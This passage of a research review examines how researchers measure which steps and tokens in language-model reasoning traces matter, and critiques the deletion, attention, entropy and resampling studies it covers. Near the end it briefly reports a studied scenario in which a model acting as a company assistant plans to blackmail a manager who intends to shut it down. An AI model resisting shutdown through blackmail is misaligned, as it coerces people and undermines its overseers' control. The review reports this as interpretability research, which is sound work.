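Deleting step 2 or step 3 alone changes nothing, but if both are deleted, the model no longer reaches the answer. A test that deletes each step on its own would give all the importance to step 1, although step 1 can't produce the answer alone. The greedy search avoids this mistake because it tests each deletion against the steps that remain. If it deletes step 2 first, it has to keep step 3, and vice versa. Both results are correct, even though they keep different steps.

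The order of deletion can also change the size of the result. Suppose the trace about 66666 had only steps 2, 7 and 9. A search that deletes step 7 first would keep steps 2 and 9, while one that deletes step 2 first would keep only step 7. Chowdhury and Manocha prove that tested deletion always ends in an *irreducible* set, from which no single step can be removed without losing the answer. Each accepted deletion shortens the trace and preserves the answer, so the process must end, and it ends only when every further deletion fails. But an irreducible set may not be the smallest one, and there can be several smallest sets. The percentages from a greedy search are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest core, apart from the effects of lucky samples.

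Redundancy also complicates their finding that the top three steps hold 65% of the total necessity score in traces of about ten steps. They score a step by how much less likely the original answer becomes without it, so, as they note, two steps that can replace each other may both score near zero. The 65% therefore describes how concentrated the irreplaceable support is, and a group of interchangeable steps can be vital while adding almost nothing to the total score.

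Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, detect steps like these by slightly changing the numbers in one step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to measure the step's necessity, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to measure its sufficiency. In the multiplication example, changing the numbers in step 3's check should do little harm if step 2 is correct, so step 3 would score low on necessity. If step 2 is already wrong, the correct check could rescue the answer, so step 3 would score high on sufficiency. In real traces, the two scores for a step often differ. A correct check doesn't always rescue the answer, though, because models sometimes continue from the earlier error anyway.

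When Nikankin and colleagues deleted or replaced single steps in real traces and left the rest intact, the vast majority of changes had no meaningful effect on whether the model could answer. By itself, this is weak evidence of redundancy. The core makes up only about 14% of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's HARP traces, so most single deletions would do nothing even if every core step were irreplaceable. But Nikankin and colleagues add that the model can recover the answer from other steps even when an important one is missing, in which case the trace contains more than one sufficient set of steps.

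### Can the model's activations reveal the core?

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal vectors, its *activations*, contain information about which steps belong to the core. They trained a *probe*, a small neural network that uses the activations at one step to predict whether that step is important or removable. They labeled core steps as important and steps that the activation-based method dropped in its first stage as removable. They left out the steps in between, which makes the task easier. There were equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time.

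The probes reached 80% to 84% accuracy across the five models and two datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most about 60%, even when given the whole trace. The activations at a step depend only on that step and what came before, so they contain the information before the model writes the later steps that use it.

The probe might only be learning to reproduce the ranking behind its labels, because that ranking is based on the model's gradients and the probe reads the same model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues ran two controls. With labels assigned at random, the probes fell to 50%. With labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients, they still reached 75% to 83%. The signal therefore seems to reflect whether the search could remove a step rather than how the gradient method ranked it.

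The second control also limits how arbitrary the cores can be. If two steps are interchangeable, the random deletion order decides which one survives, and no probe can predict the survivor more than half the time. If a share $q$ of the labels were decided this way, the best possible accuracy would be $1 - q/2$. An accuracy of 75% to 83% means that $q$ is at most about a third to a half. So a good part of the core doesn't depend on the order of deletion, even if some of its steps could be swapped for others.

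### Which traces does the result cover?

The core size of 23% applies to only about a quarter of the 500 problems in MATH-500, because the filters excluded the rest. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finished 437 problems within the limit of 8,000 tokens. It needed its reasoning on 314 of those, and it got 279 of the 314 right. Only 130 traces were still sufficient without their shortcut steps.

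Including the excluded problems would affect the average in different ways. Problems that the model can solve without reasoning would lower it, because their smallest sufficient set is empty. Traces that failed without their shortcut steps have no sufficient set that leaves those steps out. If the search could keep some of the real work in those steps, these traces might need larger sets. The token limit also excludes many of the longest attempts, which probably include the hardest problems.

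Because the search covers only correct traces, the result also doesn't show how models go wrong. A wrong answer could depend on one bad step or on an error repeated throughout the trace. With little change, the search could test this by finding which steps are enough to reproduce the wrong answer.

When a sentence states the answer, researchers could blank out the number and keep the working around it, rather than delete the whole sentence. Some of the traces that failed without their shortcut steps could then succeed.

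## Do different importance measures pick the same tokens?

If a small set of tokens carries the reasoning, different ways of measuring importance should find roughly the same set. So far they agree only in part. A measure based on attention gives higher scores to ordinary content words, while one based on trial deletions gives higher scores to numbers and symbols. Results based on entropy reverse depending on whether the researchers removed tokens or steps.

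### Deleting the least useful token first

The most direct way to find out whether a token matters is to delete it and see what changes. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, do this with a method called *greedy pruning*. It starts with a question $Q$, a finished trace of $n$ tokens, an answer $A$ and a keep fraction $\rho$, and then runs a loop:

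1. For every token still in the trace, calculate how probable the text would be to the model without that one token.
2. Delete the token whose absence leaves this probability highest, and record its place in the order of deletion.
3. Start again with the shortened trace, and stop when $\lceil \rho n \rceil$ tokens remain.

The tokens deleted first are the least important. This method uses probabilities instead of the sampled answers used in the search for a core of steps, so it can distinguish a useless token from a slightly useful one.

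The ranking depends on which text has to stay probable. If $R_K$ is the part of the trace that remains, the two objectives are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ANS}} = \log P(A \mid Q, R_K), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{JOINT}} = \log P(R_K, A \mid Q).$$

The first requires only that the answer be preserved. The second also requires the remaining trace to look like something the model would write. Singh and Hakkani-Tür use the second for their main results.

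The joint objective adds up the log-probabilities of all the remaining tokens, so deleting a token also removes that token's own term from the sum. Suppose the model gave one token a probability of 5%, which is a log-probability of −3.0, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later text by 1.0. The total still rises by 2.0. Suppose another token had a probability of 99%, or −0.01, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later text by 0.5. The total then falls by 0.49. Greedy pruning deletes the first token, even though the later text depends on it twice as much. The method therefore tends to keep predictable tokens, regardless of their influence on the answer.

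It is also slow. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length takes 75 deletions and 15,975 evaluations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs for 8,000 such traces. Cutting a 12,000-token trace to 30% of its length would take about 65 million evaluations, each on a much longer text. They therefore tested traces of up to about 500 tokens, from ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models.

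They also found that the ranking changes as the trace gets shorter. A ranking from the full trace predicted later deletions less accurately than one recalculated just before them. This makes sense if tokens can replace each other, as steps can. A retention test that scores every token once, on the complete trace, can't account for these changes.

### Which kinds of token survive?

To see what greedy pruning keeps, Singh and Hakkani-Tür had a language model sort the tokens of 1,000 traces into six categories by their role in the reasoning. The traces were solutions to GSM8K problems. They compared greedy pruning with two other rankings:

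- *TokenSkip* uses a small classifier that learned from GPT-4's judgements about which words matter.
- *Surprisal* scores a token by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and deletes the most predictable tokens first.

The table shows how four of the categories fared. "Average" means the category shrank at the same rate as the whole trace.

| Kind of token | Greedy pruning | TokenSkip | Surprisal |
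|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, operators and equations | Far above average | Close to names and mathematical words | Below average |
| Mathematical words, such as "half" or "total" | Below average | Close to digits and equations | Above average |
| Names and objects, such as "Julie" or "pages" | Near average | Close to digits and equations | Inconsistent |
| Grammatical words and punctuation | Near average | Far below average | Inconsistent |

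Greedy pruning and TokenSkip both tend to remove words that refer back to something already mentioned, such as "she" and "it", early. They treat mathematical tokens differently. Pruning by surprisal nearly reverses the order of greedy pruning, because it removes predictable tokens and the digits of a calculation are often predictable.

The joint objective's preference for predictable tokens explains some of that reversal. It can't explain all of it, because digits and equations also survived at an above-average rate when the objective protected only the answer. The differences between categories were smaller with that objective, possibly because the answer appears in the trace. Once the model can copy the answer, the order of the other deletions hardly affects the answer's probability.

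The ranking also depends on which model is used to measure importance. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür replaced a Qwen model with the weaker Llama-2-7B, digits and equations were still kept, and referring words were still removed early. But names moved from below average to above average in the ranking, and grammatical words were removed sooner.

At face value, greedy pruning and attention favour different tokens. Most of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that score highly in the attention study by Guo and colleagues would fall into categories that greedy pruning keeps at an average rate or below. The digits and operators that greedy pruning keeps would count as scaffolding in that study. A firmer comparison would require running both measures on the same traces with the same categories.

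### Training a student on what is left

Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the pruned text instead of testing whether a model could answer directly from it. They reasoned that a model should learn more from a trace that keeps its important tokens than from one without them. Two stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The researchers pruned these solutions and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which then wrote their own solutions to new problems.

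The comparison covered greedy pruning, TokenSkip, surprisal, uniform random deletion and *H2O*, a cache-eviction method that scores a token by the total attention it gets from all later tokens. All five methods cut the same solutions to the same lengths. Student models trained on greedily pruned text scored highest throughout. On GSM8K, surprisal and random deletion did especially badly when most of the trace was removed.

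The students also copied the style of their training text. Those trained on complete traces wrote an average of 189 tokens per solution, while those trained on traces cut to 70% wrote 134.

This is good evidence that greedy pruning produces useful training text, but weaker evidence about which tokens are important, because text can be useful for training for other reasons. The joint objective favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, and such text is probably easier to learn from. Consistent with this, student models did worse when the objective covered only the answer, even though that objective is closer to what people usually mean by a token's importance.

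### Does attention measure importance?

Researchers argued about this before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in small text classifiers often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model, not just the attention weights.

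Guo and colleagues cite the reply to support their importance score, but the support is weak. Rebutting the claim that attention explains nothing doesn't show that summing attention weights ranks tokens correctly.

Attention weights may not show which tokens matter most, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. The second token contributes more than three times as much with a sixth of the attention. Later layers may then amplify either contribution or make no use of it.

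Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested how well attention predicts their own measure. For each token, they recorded the average attention it got from later tokens in each head of each layer. They trained a small network to predict from these averages how probable the text would be without the token. After training on 200 GSM8K examples, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 new examples.

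That is a strong result if it compares tokens within a trace. It would be less impressive if it pools tokens from different traces, because some traces are far more probable than others whichever token is missing, and the network could get much of the correlation by recognizing those traces.

Yet H2O, which sums the same kind of weights, gave worse training text than greedy pruning. So attention probably contains information about which tokens matter, but a plain sum over all heads extracts it poorly. Guo and colleagues also use a plain sum, so their score could easily beat random selection and still miss many of the tokens that a better combination of heads would find.

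Direct attention from the answer also misses indirect influence, such as that of the conversion to decimal on the final "19" in the trace about 66666. Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, treat the steps as junctions in a network of pipes that runs from the question to the answer. The attention one step pays to another sets the width of the pipe between them. A step's importance is the drop in the greatest possible flow when they remove that step:

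$$\Delta F_k = F - F_{-k}.$$

If the only path to the answer passes through three consecutive steps, each gets full credit, whereas direct attention might credit only the last.

To test such scores, Dong and Fan planted irrelevant steps in 70 correct traces. These were empty remarks about the work so far, distractions, steps from other problems, and copies of real steps in the wrong place. They then removed between one and 11 steps and counted how many of those were planted. Removing steps based on the attention-based scores caught clearly more planted steps than removing them at random.

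Dong and Fan also tried using each step's average perplexity. Removing the least surprising steps worked almost as well as attention for the empty remarks, but removing the most surprising steps worked better for steps in the wrong place. They call average perplexity an unreliable measure of importance because nobody knows in advance which kind of useless step a trace contains.

The experiment is valuable because the researchers know the planted steps are irrelevant. But it is easier than the real task, because a step from another problem is easier to spot than a third check of the same sum. In the small model they examined, the second half of the layers attended to a wider range of steps, and their attention scores identified the planted steps better. This is another reason not to weight every layer equally.

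### Uncertain positions and improbable tokens

Entropy and surprisal both describe uncertainty, but they can rank the same token differently because entropy depends on all the options at a position, while surprisal depends only on the one the model wrote. If a model gives "So" a probability of 0.97, "Wait" 0.02 and "But" 0.01, the entropy is 0.15, below the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens in the sample from Wang and colleagues. If the model then samples "Wait", that token's surprisal is 3.9. Filtering for high entropy would drop a token that would rank near the top by surprisal.

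*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that low probability and high entropy picked out different kinds of tokens in text that Qwen3-14B-Base wrote at the start of reinforcement learning. The least probable 1% of tokens included many instances of "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". The 1% with the highest entropy were mostly line breaks and words such as "sqrt" and "times", which name mathematical symbols in typesetting code.

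Wang and colleagues had found words like "wait" and "however" among the *high-entropy* tokens of Qwen3-8B. Both results can be right, because they come from different models and one concerns the top 1% while the other concerns the top fifth. But the difference means that high-entropy tokens aren't a fixed class of words.

### Removing the low-entropy steps

The strongest-sounding entropy result is about steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, split traces at blank lines and give each step $S_i$ the summed entropy of its $M_i$ tokens:

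$$H(S_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{M_i} H_{i,j}.$$

They argue that steps with low entropy are redundant, and prove that

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j}).$$

The left side is the information a step adds about the answer $A$ for a reader who already has every other step. The right side is the step's entropy given the steps before it. If the model was certain to write a step, that step gives such a reader no new information.

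However, the theorem is about information, and a model may need a step for its computation. The line "6 × 65,536 = 393,216" contains no information in this sense, because the numbers on the left already determine the result, but a model that can't do the multiplication in one go still needs it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a high-entropy step may be no more useful than a low-entropy one.

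In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used 50 mathematics problems and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, one of the two models in the retention test on thinking tokens. They replaced a growing share of the steps with a marker meaning "skipped", then had the model answer.

- When they removed the steps with the lowest entropy first, accuracy held until 80% of the steps were gone.
- When they removed steps at random, it began to fall at 40%.
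- When they removed the steps with the highest entropy first, it fell immediately. Beyond 40% it was lower than with no trace at all.

The 80% of steps that were removed held only about 40% of the tokens, so the remaining fifth made up about 60% of the text. The result is therefore not an 80/20 rule when measured in tokens.

The steps they kept were also about six times as long on average as the ones they removed, since the kept 20% of steps contained 60% of the tokens and the removed 80% contained 40%. Scoring each step by the sum of its token entropies would produce this difference, because a 60-token step with an average entropy of 0.2 scores 12, while a five-token step with an average of 0.8 scores only 4. Li and colleagues recognize the problem and define a version that divides by the number of tokens, but they refer to the sum when they describe the pruning procedure.

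The comparison with random removal is unfair because low-entropy steps are shorter. Removing 80% of the steps at random removes about 80% of the text, while removing the 80% with the lowest entropy removes only about 40%. Random removal takes out about 40% of the text when it removes 40% of the steps, which is where accuracy began to fall in that condition. Accuracy therefore starts to fall after about the same amount of text is removed in both conditions. Removing high-entropy steps first has the opposite problem, since the first fifth of the steps removed contains about 60% of the text. Entropy may still be a useful guide, but the experiment doesn't show that it is. A fair test would remove the same number of tokens in every condition.

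### Was there really no loss?

The larger tests suggest that removing 80% of the steps lowers accuracy slightly. The table shows the percentage accuracy with the full trace and after the removal.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 35.7 → 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 84.4 → 82.2 | 65.5 → 58.6 | 58.6 → 51.7 |
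| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 91.1 | 79.3 → 81.5 | 76.9 → 76.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4 → 91.8 | 79.1 → 74.1 | 66.7 → 65.5 |

Each drop of about seven points on AIME is a difference of two problems, so these drops are weak evidence by themselves. The one improvement, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, is even weaker evidence. The percentages match 23 correct out of 29 before the removal and 22 out of 27 after it. If those were the counts, the model got one fewer problem right, and its score rose because two fewer problems were counted.

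The most reliable figures come from two large collections of mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on 90,000. These drops are small, but with this many problems they are unlikely to be noise.

Li and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B without a reasoning trace, which gives a baseline for measuring how much the trace helps. Without thinking, the model scored 88.5% on MATH500 and 62.1% on AIME 2024. The shortened trace kept 84% of the full trace's improvement over this baseline on MATH500 and 70% on AIME 2024.

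### Keeping the low-entropy tokens

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, tested whether removing high-entropy tokens sharply reduces accuracy, as it should if those tokens are the valuable part. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B solve problems from GSM8K, MATH500, AIME24 and AMC23, kept only the thinking tokens with the lowest entropy, and fed the filtered trace back to the model for a final answer.

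Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly with 80% or 60% of the tokens left, but fell sharply with 40%. Huang, Lu and Zhang conclude that the high-entropy tokens mostly cause excessive exploration, and that removing them reduces noise.

*PEAR* compares these results with the full trace but not with a random 60% or the highest-entropy 60%. The test therefore shows that removing the most uncertain tokens does little harm, but not that removing other tokens would do more. The filtered traces may also do well because they contain repeated answers. A model is usually confident when it repeats an answer it has already worked out, so a filter that keeps low-entropy tokens probably keeps many copies of the answer.

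Another experiment suggests that hesitation words matter less than they seem to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "however" less likely while a model was writing. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy hardly fell. But the model could reason differently without those words, so the experiment doesn't show what they do in a finished trace.

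### Why the entropy results differ

Li and colleagues find that discarding low-entropy text barely changes the model's performance, and Huang, Lu and Zhang find the same for high-entropy text, so the two results appear to conflict.

Both groups tested Qwen3-8B, so a difference between models can't explain this. The way Li and colleagues removed steps doesn't explain it either. They compared their skip marker with a generic mask, the words "and then", and plain deletion. With 80% of the steps removed, accuracy was 74% in all four cases. With 90% removed, it was 70% for the skip marker and "and then", and 68% for the generic mask and plain deletion, a difference of one problem out of 50.

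The unit removed, token or step, explains much more. Li and colleagues also removed individual tokens with the lowest entropy, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than 20% of the tokens were gone, while removing whole steps did no harm until about 40% of the tokens were gone. So the two groups agree that a model can lose only about the most predictable fifth of its tokens, but can lose the least predictable two-fifths.

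The content of the tokens may explain this result. Without its predictable tokens, a line such as "6 × 65,536 = 393,216" might shrink to "6 × 65 = 39", which is worse than omitting the line. Removing a "however" or a "wait" leaves the arithmetic intact. Removing a whole step leaves the other steps complete. Li and colleagues conclude that traces should be shortened by removing whole steps rather than individual tokens, and their results support this for low-entropy text.

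The amount of text kept also matters. Li and colleagues kept about 60% of the tokens, and the traces in *PEAR* also worked at 60% but failed at 40%. Randomly removing steps began to hurt performance at around the same point. Three quite different selections worked with roughly 60% of the text, so which 60% is kept may not matter very much, as long as the pieces are readable.

Two sets that each contain 60% of a trace must share at least 20% of it, and two random ones share 36% on average, so even sets based on opposite principles can have many tokens in common. At 30%, the level in the attention-based retention test, two sets may share nothing, and random ones would share an average of 9% of the trace, or 30% of each set. Researchers who want to show that a few tokens are vital could take the top 30% of tokens from the same traces under several measures and report how far the overlap exceeds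 30% of each set.

If measures that work equally well overlap little in their top picks, 30% of the tokens could still be enough, because each measure may find a different sufficient subset. But it would be false that the other 70% contribute next to nothing, because some of them would be another measure's top picks. The evidence so far makes a small overlap more likely than a large one. Greedy pruning and TokenSkip both treat referring words as dispensable, but the measures differ on numbers, mathematical words and expressions of doubt. For now, "the important tokens" means little without the measure, the unit and the model that produced the ranking.

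## How often does a single step change the outcome?

The measures compared so far score parts of a finished trace. *Resampling* instead compares rollouts from before and after a step to test whether the step changed the likely outcome.

Suppose a researcher cuts the trace about the binary digits of 66666 just before step 3, where the model sets out to check its answer by converting to decimal, and samples 50 rollouts from that point. In this invented example, 20 of them end in 19. Of 50 new rollouts sampled after step 3, 43 end in 19, so the step raised the chance of that answer from 0.40 to 0.86, a difference of 0.46. If 44 of 50 rollouts end in 19 after step 4, which does the first two multiplications, that step adds only 0.02.

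In reinforcement learning, this difference is the step's *advantage*. If $V(s)$ is the probability that a rollout from the text $s$ ends in a given answer, the advantage of the next step $a$ is

$$A(s,a) = V(s \circ a) - V(s),$$

where $s \circ a$ is the text with the step added. The given answer can be the correct one, or it can be whatever the original trace concluded, right or wrong.

### Telling a jump from noise

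In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the advantage of every step in several thousand responses. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, AMC23, MATH500 and GSM8K. Each model wrote ten responses per problem. They split each response into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts at each step.

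Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that adds a long trace before the solution. Most of the data come from responses with thinking off, which can still run to dozens of steps. Du and colleagues also tested the smallest model with thinking on, using three of the benchmarks and excluding responses longer than 600 steps.

They call a step *consequential* if it changes the probability of the response's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty rollouts per step are too few to detect such a change by comparing neighbouring steps. When the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 50 rollouts is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates by about 10. A reliable comparison would take roughly 392 rollouts per step.

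They therefore use a *changepoint* method, which treats the probability as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps. The estimate for a 25-step stretch uses 1,250 rollouts. They count a jump only if it is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and can be located at a single step from the data.

To check the method, Du and colleagues split each set of rollouts in half. Of the steps that the method selected from one half, 97% to 99% passed the same test in the other. Of the steps selected by comparing neighbouring steps directly, only 10% to 36% did. In simulations, the method caught 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of those of 0.15, so the true number of consequential steps is probably higher than reported. The method can also overcount by attributing to one step a rise that was spread over several.

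### How rare are consequential steps?

With thinking off, 1.8% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential in a test set from five of the benchmarks, and 2.3% were consequential on AMC23. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5%.

Those percentages make the thinking traces look far more concentrated than they are, because the traces are much longer. The counts of consequential steps that Du and colleagues report work out to about 1.3 per response with thinking off and 0.8 with it on. These averages cover different sets of benchmarks, but they differ by less than a factor of two, while the percentages differ by a factor of four.

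The percentage of consequential steps is also low partly because the net change in probability can't exceed 1, however long the trace is. The probability after one step is the probability before the next, so the advantages in a trace add up to the final probability minus the initial one. If the probability never falls, at most nine steps can each raise it by more than 0.1, whether the trace has 50 steps or 1,000. If it rises and falls, more steps can do so.

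Responses to easy problems are less likely to contain a consequential step. With thinking off, nearly every response to an AIME problem had at least one, while responses to GSM8K and MATH500 problems often had none. If a model already gets a problem right in 49 of 50 attempts, no step can raise its chances by much.

An experiment with a hint shows the same effect on a fixed set of questions. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thinking on, 100 online posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. Of the responses to the plain question, 58% had a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the figure dropped to 15%. The model still wrote a trace of similar length, but from the start it was usually going to agree with the expert.

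### Which steps are they?

The researchers had a language model sort the steps by function, then compared how often steps of each kind were consequential. The table shows the kinds with the highest rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K.

| | Responses with a right answer | Responses with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | Expressing doubt or backtracking; checking earlier work | Stating the final answer |
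| Thinking on | Calculating; expressing doubt or backtracking | Stating the final answer |

The last column suggests that these models often settle on a wrong answer only when they write it down. With thinking on, the order also depends on the benchmark. Doubt and backtracking come first on both AIME sets, and calculation comes first on GSM8K.

It's hard to tell from a step's type whether a particular step mattered. One long response to a geometry problem included two steps that raised a possible mistake. The first was a proposal to recheck the problem setup, and the chance of the model reaching its final answer didn't change. The second, 85 steps later, was about the coordinates of point A, where the model had written a wrong sign. The chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader who didn't already know where the mistake was would have had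 no reason to expect the second step to matter more than the first.

### Likely to be right from the first step

Du and colleagues also sorted responses by how the chance of a *correct* answer changed from beginning to end. In some responses, the chance was clearly above one half at every step, meaning that at least 32 of the 50 rollouts from each step were correct. Turning thinking on raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. With thinking off, the share was 25% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest.

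The 61% is probably somewhat too high because the researchers left out responses of more than 600 steps, which made up 19% of the total and probably came mostly from hard problems. Even if none of those responses belonged in this group, its share would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

Each rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows, often hundreds of steps. A high initial probability of success therefore means that the model will reliably work out the answer if it can continue. The measurement doesn't show that thinking and scale help because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to write, as Du and colleagues conclude. To test whether the model already has the answer, a researcher would have to stop it at the first step and prompt it to answer immediately.

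### Predictable steps can still be necessary

The same distinction explains why the other 98% or 99% of the steps can't be dropped. A step has little or no advantage if the model was going to write it anyway, as with the multiplications in the trace about 66666. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may still need such a step.

Du and colleagues prove a formula that relates a step's advantage to what the model would lose by writing something else. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes step $a$ at this point, and let $A_{\text{other}}$ be the difference between continuing with $a$ and continuing with something else. Then

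$$A(s,a) = (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{other}}(s,a).$$

Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time. It reaches the right answer in 95% of rollouts with that step and 15% of rollouts without it. Its overall chance of success before the step is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 15% = 87%. The step's advantage is 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08, which is too small to be consequential, even though the success rate is 80 percentage points lower when the model writes something else.

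A step that the model writes at least 90% of the time cannot have an advantage above 0.1, even if the outcome depends heavily on it. High advantages can occur only where the model might easily have written something different. Advantage resembles token entropy in this respect, so a low value of either is only weak evidence that the text at that point is useless.

### Comparing a step with its alternatives

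Bogdan and colleagues tried to measure how much a step affects the outcome compared with something different in its place. They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence.

They compare the distributions of final answers with and without the sentence, using a measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

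$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the share of rollouts that end in answer $a$ without the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. In the example with step 3, if every rollout ends in either 19 or 20, the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.40/0.86) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.14) = 0.57. Unlike an advantage, the divergence doesn't show whether the step helped or hurt, and it can be large when a step only replaces one wrong answer with another.

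When the researchers resample from just before a sentence, the model may write much the same sentence again, so they keep only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning. They judge this with a small model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. The filter is most needed for predictable sentences, but those also leave the fewest usable rollouts. If the model writes the same thing 90% of the time, only about ten of the 100 rollouts remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable.

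On this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt had more influence on average than those that recall a fact or calculate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Plans make up 15.5% of the sentences and expressions of doubt 14.0%. The comparison is between category averages, so it doesn't show that this roughly 30% of sentences accounts for most of the influence, or what share of the total the strongest sentences hold.

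Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence gives a different ranking, with calculations at the top. *Oops, Wait* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the probability of the correct answer jumped sharply in every trace that reached that answer. Such a jump can come long after the decision that led to it, as in the trace about 66666.

Models often regenerate a deleted idea, so in *Thought Branches* Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled repeatedly to find rollouts in which a sentence's content never came back. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down, and it has material it could use to blackmail him. Every kind of sentence had seemed about equally influential under the earlier measure, which understated the effect of sentences planning the blackmail because the model tended to write the plan anyway. When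 the content had to stay absent, those planning sentences were clearly more influential than the others, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

### Removing one step, or showing it alone

Editing each step once takes much less compute. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) asked 16 models to reason step by step about short tasks. It then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which it calls necessity. It also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer, which it calls sufficiency. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for judging whether a film review is positive and for GSM8K problems.

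| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini and the distilled DeepSeek models use their steps, while most of the other models write steps that are decorative or interchangeable. But the figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. The review stays in the prompt throughout, and there are only two possible verdicts. If o4-mini had given a verdict each time it was shown a single sentence, it would have reversed its verdict 98% of the time. More likely, many of these tests produced no readable answer and the software counted that as a change.

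Kimi-K2.5's low scores without reasoning may also come from unreadable answers. The model is the main example of steps that help collectively but not individually, because reasoning seemed to raise its GSM8K accuracy from 2% to 96% while its step necessity was only 1.4%. Without reasoning, it scored 3% on the film reviews, where even random guessing would score about 50% if the answers were readable. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter formatting instructions and got 0%, which they take as proof that the model can't answer without reasoning, though this score is also far below chance. They also report that an error in reading answers once produced a necessity of 73% for Claude Opus on a news-sorting task, which fell to 3.5% when corrected.

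The low necessity figures are more credible, since unreadable answers would push them up. They show that strong models rarely change their answer to an easy question when one sentence is missing. The model may be able to answer from the question alone, or the remaining sentences may be enough.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out the second explanation. They argue that if a trace contains $k$ independent routes to the answer, necessity is at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply an implausible 1,000 routes. But the formula makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, and they treat it as the minimum. Two complete routes, as in the trace about 66666, are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

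### Turning points and gradual drift

Resampling gives good evidence that turning points exist, at least when fairly small models work on problems they sometimes get wrong. Du and colleagues found jumps with a median size of about 0.31, and nearly all of them reappeared in the second half of the rollouts. But models reach many answers without such a jump.

Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 rollouts at points along correct traces for AIME 2024 problems. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces had a very sharp rise in the chance of success. The researchers infer that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. But for four of the six models, fewer than half the traces had such a rise.

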